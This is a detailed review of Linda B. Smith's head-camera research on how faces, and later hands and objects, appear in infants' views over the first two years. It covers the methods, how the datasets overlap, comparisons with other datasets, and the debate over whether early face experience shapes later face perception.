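# Linda B. Smith's head-camera studies of how infants' visual experience changes

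## How the head-camera recordings were made and counted

Faces are common in the scenes in front of very young infants and become rarer as the infants grow. By the second year, hands have become common instead, and most of them are touching or holding something. Both results come from the laboratory of Linda B. Smith, a developmental psychologist at Indiana University. Researchers there have families fix a small video camera to their baby's hat and record ordinary life at home. In *From faces to hands*, Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith (2016) described the shift from faces to hands in 143 hours of video from 34 children aged one month to two years.

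Research on what the visual world contains has relied heavily on photographs, which adults take from adult height and of things adults find worth photographing. Jayaraman and Smith (2020) call such pictures biased by the mature body and visual system of the photographer. A video camera on a tripod has a different problem, because it films the same room whatever the child's age. Smith, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Contributions of head-mounted cameras to studying the visual environments of infants*, give the example of a room with a ceiling fan and some spots of dirt on the rug. The tripod camera records both, but a three-month-old in an infant seat has a good view of the fan and little chance of seeing the dirt, while an eight-month-old who crawls is much closer to the dirt.

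A head camera moves with the child's head, so it records what is in front of the child in their current posture. Researchers call this the infant-perspective view, or egocentric view. It contains information that an onlooker lacks. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, adults watched clips of parents naming objects for toddlers, with a beep in place of the name. The adults guessed the object much better from the child's view than from an observer's.

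### Recording at home

Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, give the fullest account of the procedure. The camera was a Looxcie 2, a commercial model that weighs 22 grams, does not heat up and stores three to four hours of video without a cable. At a first meeting the researchers explained the study, obtained consent, fitted a hat to the infant and showed the parents how to work the camera. Later they delivered two hats with cameras to the home and repeated the instructions. No researcher stayed for the recording, because having one in the room would have changed the scenes.

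The researchers asked parents to record four to six hours of video during a variety of daily activities, while the infant was awake and alert, and gave them up to two weeks to do it. Parents knew that the study concerned visual development and the typical range of things their infant sees. They did not know that the researchers were interested in faces or social events, since a parent who knew might well have leaned in more often.

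Afterwards the researchers told the parents more about the study and asked whether they wanted anything deleted. They also screened every video for private moments and accidental recordings, and cut 1.5% of the total. About 84% of the recordings were made in the infants' homes, 11% in outdoor or group settings, and most of the rest during car journeys.

### From video to percentages

At 30 images a second, 100 hours of video contain 10.8 million images. The researchers kept one frame for every five seconds, which left 72,150, and shuffled these into sets of 100. Coders practised on nine instruction frames, then answered yes or no to whether they saw a face or part of a face in each image. Four people judged every frame, and it counted as a face frame if at least three said yes. At least three of the four agreed on 98% of frames. The other 2% (about 4% in later samples) split evenly and counted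 as no face, so the rule leans slightly towards undercounting faces.

Figures such as "15 minutes an hour" in this research are converted from the percentage of sampled frames that contain a face. Suppose a family records four hours. Sampling one frame every five seconds gives 720 frames an hour, or 2,880 in all. If the coders find a face in 720 of the 2,880 frames, faces are in 25% of them, and 25% of an hour is 15 minutes. Nobody timed the faces, and a face that appeared only between two sampled frames was not counted.

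Jayaraman and colleagues checked whether the sampling distorted the result. Sampling one frame every ten seconds gave the same patterns. Sampling again from new starting points changed an infant's proportion of face frames by less than one percentage point on average, though by as much as nine points for one infant.

Coders then went through the face frames a second time, now in chronological order, and noted whose face it was, whether both eyes were visible, and how far away the face was. They judged distance by matching each face to templates of an average woman's face photographed at one-foot steps from the camera. A second team recoded a fifth of the frames and agreed with the first about 98% of the time on identity and distance, and 93% on the eyes. Two years later, in *Why are Faces Denser in the Visual Experiences of Younger Than Older Infants?*, Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2017)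 added a question about whether any part of another person was in view, and discarded the 1.6% of images in which the only body was the infant's own.

This work is slow. In the 2015 study, the first face question alone took nearly 289,000 separate judgements. In *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science*, Nikolov, Yurkovic‐Harding and colleagues (2026) have since compared 13 automatic face detectors with hand coding of young children's head-camera and eye-tracker video. Two detectors, YOLOv11Face and RetinaFace, agreed well with the human coders.

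### A growing corpus with overlapping samples

The first report, *Developmental See-Saws* (Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith, 2013), used a looser procedure than the later ones. The camera sat on a hat or a body harness, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, coded the images. Coders of infant frames answered several questions about each image, while coders of toddler frames answered one question at a time, so part of any difference between infants and toddlers in that report could come from the way the questions were asked. The corpus had roughly doubled by 2017, and it grew again for *Faces in early visual environments are persistent not just frequent* (Jayaraman and Smith, 2018). It was called Homeview by the time Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues used part of it to train computer models in *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023).

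| Year | Source | Hours | Children | Ages (months) | Frames coded | Overlap with earlier samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Jayaraman and colleagues | 78 | 23 | 1–24 | 56,427 | first sample |
| 2015 | Jayaraman and colleagues | over 100 | 22 | 1–11 | 72,150 | not stated |
| 2016 | Fausey and colleagues | 143 | 34 | 1–24 | about 103,000 (worked out from the hours) | all 22 children from 2015 |
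| 2017 | Jayaraman and colleagues | 151 | 36 | 1–24 | 108,984 | 34 of the 36 |
| 2018 | Jayaraman and Smith | 232 | 51 | 1–15 | 167,541 | 24 of the 51 |
| 2023 | Sheybani and colleagues | about 500 | 101 | 2–24 | no hand count | grown from the 2016 corpus |

The studies in this table share infants, so they are not half a dozen independent confirmations of one result. The 2017 study added only two children to the corpus. It used different frames from the recordings of the 22 infants in the 2015 study, and the researchers said their face count was not a completely independent replication. The 2018 study added 27 infants who had not appeared in the earlier papers, but Jayaraman and Smith pooled them with the earlier infants by age group, so the new infants do not provide a separate test either.

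The total number of coded frames in Jayaraman and Smith's 2018 paper is exactly six times too large. The paper reports over a million frames, and its table gives a total of 1,005,246, but the six age groups in the table add up to 167,541. That sum fits the recording time, since 232.7 hours at 720 frames an hour should give 167,544. It is unclear how the error arose. It should not affect the percentage of face frames at each age, because each age group's frame count fits its hours of recording.

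### What the camera misses

A head camera shows where the head points, but the eyes can point elsewhere. Smith and colleagues review measurements of 6- and 12-month-olds in which the head always turned less far than the eyes, by under 5 degrees for targets within 30 degrees of straight ahead and by over 10 degrees for targets far out to the side. Such gaps usually close within half a second. Smith and colleagues also put eye trackers on 13- to 24-month-olds playing with toys at a table. The children's heads were moving most of the time, yet over 80% of their gaze fell in a central region that made up 36% of the image. Drawing on several eye-tracking studies, Jayaraman and Smith put the chance that gaze falls inside the head-camera image at over 97%.

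That is good evidence for toy play, but weaker evidence for a two-month-old in a parent's arms. The toy-play study also used a camera with a wider diagonal field of view than the Looxcie used in homes (118 degrees against 75), so the central region of its image covered roughly as wide an angle as the Looxcie's whole image. The share of gaze that falls outside the Looxcie's image could therefore be well above 3%.

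How closely infants' heads and eyes point in the same direction also changes with age. Franchak, Smith and Yu (2024), in *Developmental Changes in How Head Orientation Structures Infants' Visual Attention*, analysed 99 play sessions with 41 infants between 9 and 24 months old. Each infant sat in a highchair across from a caregiver, with three toys on the table, and wore a head-mounted eye tracker. When nine-month-olds looked at a toy, it was on average 156 pixels from the centre of the camera image, and a face they looked at was 174 pixels away. At 24 months, the averages were 139 pixels for toys and 193 for faces. Toys that the child was not looking at also became better centred, which suggests that older infants simply keep their heads tilted further down. The share of the session infants spent looking at faces hardly changed with age, at about 13%.

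In the home recordings, the camera may have missed a parent's face when a toddler glanced up at it with her head still bent over a toy. This could explain some of the decline in face frames among older children. How much is hard to say, because Franchak and colleagues studied only seated play and included no infants younger than nine months.

The Looxcie's limited field of view makes the problem worse. It is 69 degrees wide but only 41 degrees high, whereas infants can detect points of light in the dark over about 90 degrees in each direction. At 60 centimetres, the camera captures a strip about 45 centimetres high, which may include a parent's face or the toy in the child's lap but often not both. In the laboratory's published protocol, *A View of Their Own*, Borjon, Schroer and colleagues (2018) advise tilting the camera slightly downwards to keep the hands in view, and acknowledge that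 it then misses the extremes of up and down. They also warn that parents place the camera less precisely than a trained researcher does. As a partial remedy, researchers at another laboratory, the Bergelson Lab, tried to put two Looxcies on each infant's hat, one pointing slightly up and the other slightly down, according to the lab's *Video Files* page.

Children contributed a little over four hours of recordings each on average, at moments their parents chose. A three-month-old is awake for about ten hours a day, so this is less than half of one waking day. Jayaraman and Smith consider this too sparse to describe any individual infant, so they pooled the children by age. The design is also cross-sectional, meaning that it compares children of different ages and does not follow the same children as they grow.

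Jayaraman and colleagues recruited middle-class families in Monroe County, Indiana, through birth records and community events. None of the 22 infants in the 2015 study regularly attended a day-care centre. The sample may also over-represent infants who are willing to wear the camera. In the laboratory, Smith and colleagues manage to place the camera on about 75% of infants and have the most trouble with those aged 15 to 18 months.

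### Homeview beside SAYCam and BabyView

In 2023, Sheybani and colleagues described Homeview as 500 hours of video from 101 infants. A later study from the laboratory, *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* by Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), analysed only about 16 hours of mealtime video, recorded by 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. People outside the laboratory can access the coded measures for the 2015 face frames through Databrary, an online library of developmental video. Raw video is often hard to access in this field. In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) note that most earlier head-camera projects with children did not obtain consent for broad sharing, though they do not single out Homeview.

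Two other collections were designed for sharing from the start. One is SAYCam, which Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) describe in *SAYCam* and released through Databrary. It follows three children from about 6 to 32 months. The families recorded roughly two hours a week, and according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), the organisers encouraged them to record one hour at a fixed time and the other at a random time. Long and colleagues put the total at 476 hours. That is about 159 hours per child, compared with about five in Homeview, but the three SAYCam children were all first children of academics.

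BabyView is larger. Its *Dataset* page lists 1,428 hours in the latest release, 2025.2, and a target of 4,000, with recording due to continue through the 2026–2027 academic year. Researchers need an institutional agreement to use the video, and families have six months to withdraw any part of it. The first version that Long and colleagues described had 868 hours from 31 families, who recorded the same children repeatedly between the ages of five months and three years. In 24 of those families, at least one parent had a graduate degree. The camera's vertical field of view is 100 degrees, enough to capture an adult's face and the object in the child's hands in the same image.

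BabyView has the most hours of video and a taller picture, and SAYCam has the most video of any one child. Of the three datasets, only Homeview has recordings from the first four months of life, when faces are most frequent in the Indiana data.

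## How often faces are in view, and how this changes with age

In Jayaraman and colleagues' 2015 study of 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months, the youngest infants had a face in view for nearly 15 minutes of every recorded hour, and the oldest for about 5 minutes. Age accounted for 42% of the variation between infants in the share of frames containing a face (R² = .42). The rest must have other sources, such as differences between families or in what parents recorded. The decline remained when the researchers left out the youngest infant, whose family recorded only 15 minutes of video.

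Other head-camera research gives a similar figure for young infants. According to the review *Face Processing in Early Development*, three-month-olds have faces in view for 21% of their day, or nearly 13 minutes an hour.

### Few people, close up, with both eyes showing

The 2015 recordings showed about eight different people per infant on average, and the number did not depend on age. A few of these people supplied most of the face frames, particularly for the youngest infants. Damon, Quinn and Pascalis (2021) cite a similar result from another head-camera study, in which the main caregiver's face accounted for 44% of the time that three-month-olds had a face in view, and the second caregiver's for another 17%.

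The faces were also close. For the youngest infants, most were within two feet (about 60 centimetres) of the camera, and this share fell with age. Newborns see only coarse detail, so the features of a distant face blur together. Jayaraman and colleagues chose two feet as the cutoff because they estimated that a newborn could make out the iris of an adult's eye from about that far. Closeness matters most in the first few months, because infants' sharpness of vision improves about fivefold in the first six months. By simple geometry, a six-month-old could see the same detail from roughly ten feet.

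More than half of the faces in every infant's recordings showed both eyes, and this did not change with age. The researchers gave each face one point for belonging to one of the infant's three most frequent people, one for being within two feet and one for showing both eyes. Nearly all of the faces in the youngest infants' recordings scored at least two points. The proportion that did so fell with age, and age predicted this proportion (R² = .54) better than it predicted the number of faces.

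### Adding up the hours

Psychologists disagree about how much of human skill with faces is inborn and how much comes from practice. Jayaraman and colleagues reasoned that if infants see about 30 hours of faces by the age of three months, that would favour an inborn basis, while about 300 hours would leave more room for learning.

Smith and her colleagues estimated how many hours infants spend with a face in view by combining waking hours, taken from published sleep norms, with the share of video frames that contained a face at each age. By three months, an infant has been awake for about 800 hours, with a face in view for about 210 of them. By 11 months, the infant has been awake for about 3,100 hours, with a face in view for about 620.

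In the first three months, faces are in view for 210 of 800 waking hours, which is 26%, or almost 16 minutes an hour. Subtracting these figures from the 11-month totals gives 410 of 2,300 hours for the next eight months, which is 18%, or about 11 minutes an hour. The first three months therefore contain about a quarter of the waking time in the first 11 months, but a third of the face time.

These totals were calculated by treating 22 different infants as one typical child who grows from 1 to 11 months, and by assuming that the times parents chose to record were typical of all the time their infants were awake. The estimate is good enough to say that the three-month total is nearer 300 hours than 30, but the figure of 210 is not precise. Jayaraman and colleagues also inferred that in the early months infants see faces more often than any other single kind of object, such as a bottle or a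 dog. This is plausible, but they did not count other objects.

### Longer runs of the same face

In the larger sample of 51 infants that Jayaraman and Smith analysed in 2018, faces were in view for nearly 18 minutes an hour at 1 to 3 months and about 10 minutes an hour at 12 to 15 months. This decline is less steep than in the 2015 study, where the oldest infants had faces in view for only a third as long as the youngest. The oldest group in the 2018 sample had only six infants.

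Jayaraman and Smith also asked whether faces stay in view for longer when infants are very young. Fifteen minutes of faces in an hour could consist of many glimpses or a few long encounters. To find out, they measured face runs, unbroken series of sampled frames that show the same person's face. Because the frames are five seconds apart, a run of three frames represents about 15 seconds, although the face could have left and returned between frames.

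Most runs were short at every age. Among the youngest infants, 60% of runs lasted a single frame, compared with 70 to 77% in the older groups. About 17% of the youngest infants' runs lasted four frames or more, compared with 5 to 10% in the older groups. The faces in long runs were also more likely to be close, to show both eyes and to belong to one of the infant's three most familiar people. Long runs may help an infant learn that a face is the same face when it turns or the light changes, because the infant sees one view turn into the next. They also give the infant time to see a smile form or a gaze shift.

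The three properties from the 2015 study did not hold up equally well.

| Measure | Change with age in 2015 (22 infants) | Change with age in 2018 (51 infants) |
|---|---|---|
| Frames that contain a face | fell | fell |
| Faces that belong to the three most frequent people | fell | not significant (p = .20) |
| Faces within two feet | fell | not significant (p = .06) |
| Faces that show both eyes | no change | no change |

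In the larger sample, infants of all ages mostly saw a few people, close up and from the front, which weakens the 2015 claim that the youngest infants see a special kind of face. Jayaraman and Smith concluded that these properties change only slightly with age, if at all, and suggested that the youngest infants differ instead in how long a face stays in view. However, the result for closeness only just missed statistical significance at the .05 level, so a modest change is quite possible.

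A second analysis in the same paper did find that closeness and familiarity declined with age, with p-values below .001. It pooled the faces from all infants in an age group, whereas the analysis in the table allowed for differences between infants. Hundreds of frames from one family are not independent observations, so pooling makes the sample look larger than it is, and the table's result is safer. Jayaraman and Smith also pooled the face runs. The youngest group had only eight infants, so a few families who spent a lot of time face to face could have supplied many of the long runs.

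### A taller picture

The Indiana camera's vertical field of view was so narrow that it could miss faces above it. Nikolov and D'Souza (2026), in *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years*, used a camera with a vertical field of view of 116 degrees, almost three times as large. They posted cameras to the British families of 29 children aged 2 to 30 months, aiming for one child at each month of age, and asked the parents to record about an hour of play at home. A face detector found a face in about 20% of the more than 5.5 million frames recorded.

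Nikolov and D'Souza divided the picture into three horizontal bands of equal height. In the middle band, which is the most comparable with the Indiana recordings, faces became much rarer during the first year, as they did in Indiana, and then slightly more common again. In the top band, faces became more common in the first half of the second year and rarer afterwards. The bottom band contained few faces at any age.

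A toddler who has just begun to walk often has a parent standing or leaning overhead, and Nikolov and D'Souza suggest that this explains the rise in the top band. They found no significant differences between children who could not yet sit, children who could sit and children who could walk, but the groups were very small. If the pattern is real, the Indiana camera would have missed many of the faces near one-year-olds, which would account for some of the measured decline after the first birthday. Missed faces do not explain the steep early fall, because it appears in the middle of the picture.

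The median size of the faces did not change with age in this study. Faces look smaller from further away, so this is another reason to doubt that they get much further away as infants grow. However, the detector missed about a fifth of the faces that human coders found, especially partly hidden ones, and the researchers had checked it only on video from children aged 18 to 29 months. It may do worse when a parent leans in so close to a two-month-old that only half the face fits in the picture. The exact shape of the curves is also uncertain, because there was only one child at most ages.

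The type of activity may also matter. Nikolov and D'Souza point to an earlier laboratory study of play at 8, 12 and 16 months that found no decline in how often faces were in view, whereas recordings of three children's everyday lives from 6 to 32 months did show one.

### Faces in view and faces looked at

A face can be in view while the child looks at something else. In *Using Head-Mounted Eye Tracking to Examine Infant Face Looking During Naturalistic Freeplay*, Kaplan, Martinez and Yu (2025) measured both whether a face was in view and whether the child looked at it. The 35 children, aged 14 to 31 months, wore head-mounted eye trackers while playing with a parent in a laboratory furnished like a flat. Some were recorded more than once.

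The parent's face was in view for 23% of the session. The children looked at it for 19% of that time, so they spent about 5% of the session looking at a face, compared with 62% looking at toys. Nearly 40% of their looks at the face began within a quarter of a second of it coming into view. Kaplan and colleagues infer from this that the children had often turned their heads to see the face, although they did not test this directly.

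Head-camera figures for toddlers are a poor guide to how much they look at faces. Nikolov and colleagues report that faces received 2 to 12% of visual attention across several eye-tracking studies. Kaplan and colleagues tested nobody younger than 14 months, so the difference between how often faces are in view and how often infants look at them remains unknown for two-month-olds. Very young infants cannot easily turn away or pick up a toy, so they may look at a larger share of the faces in front of them.

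The 23% amounts to almost 14 minutes an hour, about as long as the youngest infants had faces in view in the 2015 home recordings. Toddlers can evidently have faces in view that often when a parent is playing with them, so part of the decline at home could reflect how families spend the day.

### A second community

In *Comparing early face experiences across two communities*, Colwell and Smith (2026) compared infants from a mid-size US town with infants from a crowded urban fishing village in India. Their sample had 112,000 images from 44 infants aged 1 to 12 months.

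The American infants saw more faces overall, while the Indian infants saw more different people. In both places, most of the faces still belonged to a few people, and most were seen from the front. Faces became rarer and further away over the first year in both communities, so the decline in frequency is not limited to one American town. Closeness also declined in the 2015 study, but not significantly in the 2018 study, so the evidence on closeness is mixed.

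### Do early faces prepare later face perception?

Newborns already prefer to look at simple face-like patterns, such as two dark blobs inside an oval. Jayaraman and colleagues argue that this preference suits the faces caregivers show them, which are large and frontal, with visible eyes. On their account, seeing such faces for months helps set up brain circuits that the child will use much later to tell people apart. Adults do this partly by configural processing, which uses the spacing between facial features as well as the features themselves. This skill takes years to develop, so any effect of the first months would not show until much later.

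The best human evidence comes from people born with dense cataracts in both eyes. Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (*Early visual experience and face processing*, 2001) tested 14 patients who had seen no patterns or shapes for their first two to six months, but had had at least nine years of sight since treatment. The patients saw two faces in quick succession and judged whether they were the same. When the faces differed only in the spacing of the eyes and mouth, the patients were right 62% of the time, compared with 81% for people of the same age with normal sight (guessing would give 50%). When the eyes and mouth themselves differed, the patients did as well as people with normal sight.

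Early vision therefore matters for this skill. But the cataracts blocked the sight of everything, so the result does not show that the lack of faces caused the problem. The patients performed normally when locating a feature inside a geometric pattern, which suggests that the problem is specific to faces. Even so, a face-specific skill can depend on other kinds of early visual experience.

Orphanages seem to offer a closer test, since infants there can see but have few caregivers. Jayaraman and colleagues cite a study of Romanian institutions as evidence that people raised in them have trouble with configural processing as adults, which goes beyond what the study measured. According to Kungl, Bovenschen and Spangler (2017), in *Early Adverse Caregiving Experiences and Preschoolers' Current Attachment Affect Brain Responses*, children looked at photographs of their caregiver and a stranger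 while researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Institutionalized children had weaker responses to faces, and those who had moved to foster care had partly recovered. Parker and Nelson (2005), in *An event-related potential study of the impact of institutional rearing*, had also found mostly weaker responses in 72 institutionalized children aged 7 to 32 months, but neither result is about adults or the spacing of features.

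Later tests in Romania found little lasting harm to a related skill, reading emotions. In *Effects of early institutionalization on the development of emotion processing*, Moulson, Shutts and colleagues (2015) tested children aged 8 to 10. Children randomly assigned to stay in institutional care needed a stronger smile to recognise happiness, but made no more errors overall than other children. *The effects of early institutionalization on emotional face processing* found no significant differences between the groups in two brain responses to faces at age 12. Perhaps even the limited exposure to faces in an institution is enough for this skill. But nobody has measured how many faces these children saw, and they also had little conversation, touch and individual attention, so the orphanage evidence only weakly supports either side of the argument.

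An experiment with monkeys isolates the effect of seeing faces much better. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques raised for a year by people who wore masks, without seeing other monkeys. Brain scans afterwards found no regions specialised for faces, although regions for hands, bodies and scenes had developed normally. So seeing faces can be necessary for the brain to develop such regions. But these monkeys saw no faces at all, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an infant needs 18 minutes an hour or would do equally well with 10.

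Babies also seem to be somewhat prepared for faces before they have seen any. *Face detection mechanisms* describes a study that found a distinct brain response to face-like patterns in babies one to four days old, who had had little time to learn. Jayaraman and colleagues accept that inborn preparation and early experience may work together.

The head-camera recordings cannot show how much seeing faces contributes to face perception, because they do not measure how well any infant perceives faces. To find out, researchers would need much longer recordings of each infant and would have to test the same children years later. Even then, a link between seeing faces early and perceiving them well later could arise because parents who spend more time face to face with their babies also talk to them more.

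## The shift from faces to hands and objects

As faces become rarer in infants' views, hands become more common. Jayaraman and colleagues first reported this in 2013 for children in four age groups.

| | 1–3 months | 7–9 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Frames with a face | 29% | 15% | 11% | 7% |
| Frames with a hand | 1% | 6% | 28% | 32% |
| Share of hand frames that show the child's own hand | 5% | 35% | 44% | 46% |
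| Share of own-hand frames in which that hand touches something | 0% | 68% | 68% | 77% |
| Share of touching frames in which it holds a small object | – | 19% | 54% | 61% |

Each of the last three rows gives a share of the row above it, so multiplying down a column from the hand row gives the share of all frames in which the child's own hand is holding something. That share rises from about 0.3% of frames, or ten seconds an hour, at 7 to 9 months to about 7%, or four minutes an hour, at 24 months.

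Jayaraman and colleagues described a sequence in which other people's hands come first, then the child's own hands, then touching, then holding. This sequence describes proportions. Other people's hands also became more common, from about 1% of frames at 1 to 3 months to at least 17% at 24 months, so the child's hands did not replace them. The first step rests on very few images. Hands appeared in about 1% of the youngest group's 13,865 frames, or about 139, and 5% of those showed the infants' own hands, so the finding that these hands touched nothing comes from roughly seven images.

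The hand figures for the two younger groups are probably too low. Coders of toddler frames were asked whether they saw a human hand. Coders of infant frames chose from a list: bare hands, bare feet, other body parts, clothed body parts, or two or more of these. A parent's hand usually appears with a sleeve or a forearm, so a careful coder would often have chosen the last option, which does not record whether one of the parts was a hand. Jayaraman and colleagues analysed only the answers that indicated bare hands. If they left out the mixed answers, they missed many hands in the infant frames and made the later rise look steeper than it was. The face questions were almost the same for both groups, so the fall in faces is more certain than the size of the rise in hands.

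Fausey and colleagues published the main study of the shift in 2016. It used nearly twice as much video and found the same pattern. The rise was in views of other people's hands, so it was not just due to toddlers waving their own hands in front of the camera.

At all ages, most of the hands in view were touching objects. Smith and Slone (2017), in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, report such contact in over 85% of the images that contain hands. Jayaraman and Smith, in *The Infant's Visual World*, list the hands' typical actions as showing, giving, attaching and moving things.

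Fausey and colleagues also found that faces and hands appeared together more often than chance would predict. In the 2013 figures for 24-month-olds, 7% of frames contained a face, 32% contained a hand, and 34% contained at least one of the two, so about 5% must have contained both. If faces and hands appeared independently, only about 2% would have. They probably appear together because a person who moves in front of a child brings both into view. Jayaraman and colleagues called the shift from faces to hands with age a "see-saw", but at any given moment a hand is more likely to be in view when a face is.

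Faces appear more often early and hands more often later, but neither appears in most frames at any age. In the youngest group of the 2013 study, 71% of frames contained no face, and at 24 months 68% contained no hand. Descriptions of this research sometimes go beyond what these counts support. For example, the review *What have we learned about infant visual attention* describes young infants' visual experience as initially dominated by their caregivers' faces.

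### People stay in view, but their faces leave it

Feeding, washing and soothing a newborn put an adult directly in front of the baby, and a two-year-old needs less of this care. Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith therefore suggested in 2015 that people are in front of older infants less often. In their 2017 paper, they tested this people-input hypothesis against the face-input hypothesis, which holds that as infants get older, people are in view just as often and only their faces become rarer.

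Jayaraman and colleagues counted the people in the room with an infant, the people with any part of their body in the infant's view, and the people whose faces were in view. They then looked at which of these counts fell with age. For example, if one adult sits beside the infant, outside the field of view, another stands in front with only her legs and hands visible, and a third leans in so that his face shows, the counts are three, two and one.

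For the first measure, the parents of 84 children aged 3, 6, 12, 18 or 24 months kept a log for 24 hours, recording every half hour how many people the child could have seen by turning round. The average was about two at every age, and at least one person was present in 95% or more of the entries made while the child was awake. Neither figure changed reliably with age. A weakness of the method is that the person filling in the log has to be near the child. The researchers told parents not to count themselves if they had come in only to write the entry, but could not check whether they followed this instruction.

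The other two measures came from the head cameras of 36 infants, nearly all of them from the earlier studies. On average, another person was in view in 39.6% of frames, and age explained almost none of the variation between infants (R² = .001). Faces appeared in 23.2% of frames from the seven youngest infants, who were three months old or younger, and in 8.8% of frames from the seven oldest, who were over 18 months. When a person was in view, the frame included a face 65% of the time for infants up to two months old and 25% of the time for children over 18 months.

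These results count strongly against the people-input hypothesis. They also mean that about 60% of the frames showed nobody except, at most, the infant.

The case for the face-input hypothesis is weaker than it looks, because Jayaraman and colleagues proposed that something in early development, perhaps a product of evolution, specifically puts faces in front of very young infants. Newborns like to look at faces, and adults find it rewarding when a baby looks back, so each draws the other into face-to-face contact. That may well be true, but anything that removes faces from the picture and leaves bodies in it would produce the same numbers, including simple geometry. A camera on a toddler's hat is about 75 centimetres above the floor. If it points straight ahead, the top of its 41-degree picture is only about 1.1 metres above the floor at a distance of one metre, not far above an adult's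 waist. A parent standing there would count as a person in view without a face, even if the toddler could see the face just by glancing up.

Jayaraman and colleagues say they do not know what causes the decline. Older infants might turn towards other things while their parents' faces are as available as before, or parents might put their faces in front of older infants less often. The researchers suspect that both happen. They point out that parents and infants move from face-to-face play towards playing with objects together, and that parents can talk to an older child from across the room.

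### Developmental gates

Smith and her colleagues attribute the changes in infants' views to "developmental gates". A gate is a change in the infant's body or abilities, such as sitting or walking, that opens some kinds of view and closes others.

For about the first six months, infants stay where adults put them. They cannot easily turn to find a face off to one side, so what they see depends largely on what adults bring in front of them, which is often the adult's own face. Babies who can crawl can approach a distant object and inspect it, but while crawling they mostly see the floor and, as Jayaraman and Smith note, have to stop and sit up to see other people.

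What infants see also depends on what they can do with their hands. Infants reach for things and hold them well before their first birthday, but Smith and Slone explain that they cannot yet sit steadily enough for long sessions of play, or rotate, stack or insert objects. A nine-month-old who grabs a block may well put it straight in their mouth. After 12 months, the recordings contain sustained stretches in which a single object takes up much of the view, because the child is holding it up and doing something with it.

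This accounts for the child's own hands, but other people's hands became more common too. Jayaraman and Smith suggest that when a child can do something with an object, others are more likely to join in. Once a toddler can put a lid on a pot, for example, a parent is more likely to sit down and do it too, which brings both pairs of hands into view doing similar things. The toddler could then visually match their own actions to someone else's. Nobody has tested this hypothesis in the home recordings.

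Jayaraman and Smith describe a related laboratory study in which Yu and Smith (2013) put eye trackers on parents and one-year-olds at the same time. The children often looked at the same thing as their parents, but they did so by following the parents' hands rather than their eyes. A toddler with few faces in view can therefore still tell what a parent is attending to.

### Posture in laboratory play

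The home studies recorded each child's age but could not relate each view to the child's posture, because a head camera does not film the child who wears it. Sanchez, Long and colleagues related the two in a Stanford University study, *Postural developments modulate children's visual access to social information*. They filmed 36 infants, 12 each at 8, 12 and 16 months, playing with a parent for about 15 minutes. A second camera in the corner of the room showed whether the infant was being carried, lying or crawling, sitting or standing, and whether the parent was close, far away or behind. Software then searched the infant's view for faces and for wrists, which were used as a proxy for hands.

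Infants had faces in view most often when standing, less often when sitting, and least often when lying, crawling or being carried. The parent's position mattered even more. The odds that a face was in view were about 14 times as high when the parent was far away as when the parent was behind the infant. Parents were often behind their infants at eight months because many of the infants needed support to sit. Once the analysis accounted for posture and the parent's position, age made no significant difference to how often faces or hands were in view.

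This supports the general idea of gates but complicates the explanation of the decline in faces. If standing brings faces into view, learning to walk should make them more common again, but in the home recordings faces were rarer at 18 and 24 months than at 7 to 9 months. Posture might explain why crawlers see fewer faces than babies in arms, but something else must outweigh it in the second year. This could be the camera's low view or the time children spend bent over toys. Walking may still bring some faces back, as Nikolov and D'Souza suggested for their wide-angle recordings.

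The effect of being carried also seems to contradict the usual account that young infants see many faces because adults hold them. The likely explanation is that adults carry older infants differently. An adult cradles a two-month-old face to face, whereas a one-year-old on a parent's hip looks out at the room. Sanchez and colleagues tested nobody younger than eight months, so they did not measure what two-month-olds see when held.

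The evidence on hands is poor. Sanchez and colleagues tilted the camera upwards to capture adults' faces, knowing that this would cut off hands at the bottom of the frame, especially the child's own. In a random sample of frames, the software also found only 29% of the wrists that people could see. Hands seemed to become somewhat more common with age, but the count missed too many to confirm or refute the rise at home.

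The statistics also overstate the certainty of posture's effect, because the model did not allow that effect to vary between infants. The researchers tried to include this variation, but the model then failed to produce a stable answer. However, a later paper, *Automated detections reveal the social information in the changing infant view* (2021), added recordings of 17 more 12-month-olds to those of the same 36 infants and again found that posture and the parent's position affected what was in view.

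In an earlier analysis from the same laboratory, *Developmental and postural changes in children's visual access to faces* (2013), Frank, Simmons and colleagues studied laboratory play across a wider age range, 4 to 20 months. They found that both age and posture substantially affected how often faces were in view. Sanchez and colleagues reused some of these recordings, so the two studies are not independent.

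### The same children over two years

All of the studies so far compared different children at different ages. Long, Kachergis and colleagues (2022), in *A longitudinal analysis of the social information in infants' naturalistic visual experience*, used the SAYCam recordings, which follow the same three children as they grow. They ran OpenPose, a program that locates body parts in images, on more than 1,700 videos and found that faces became moderately less common as the children grew. Differences between families cannot explain a decline within the same child, so this is a valuable check even with only three children, though it does not cover the first six months.

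Long and colleagues also found a higher proportion of frames with hands than earlier studies had reported. This is surprising because, as the BabyView team notes, SAYCam's narrow vertical view hides children's hands and what they are handling. The true share may therefore be higher still. But a high overall share doesn't show that hands become more common with age, so this result supports the Indiana account of hands less directly than the decline in faces supports its account of faces.

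The proportions of faces and hands also differed between the three children and between places such as the living room and the kitchen, so part of the decline in Indiana may reflect which activities families recorded.

Long and colleagues found some evidence that people, faces and hands were closer and looked larger when the children were younger. The Indiana results on the closeness of faces were mixed, and the evidence from Long and colleagues makes a real change with age a little more likely.

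### A few objects, over and over

Most of the hands in view are touching something. To show which objects infants see, Smith and Slone describe an analysis by Clerkin and colleagues (2017) of head-camera images from 147 mealtimes of infants aged 8 to 10 months. A very few kinds of object appeared often, while most kinds were rare.

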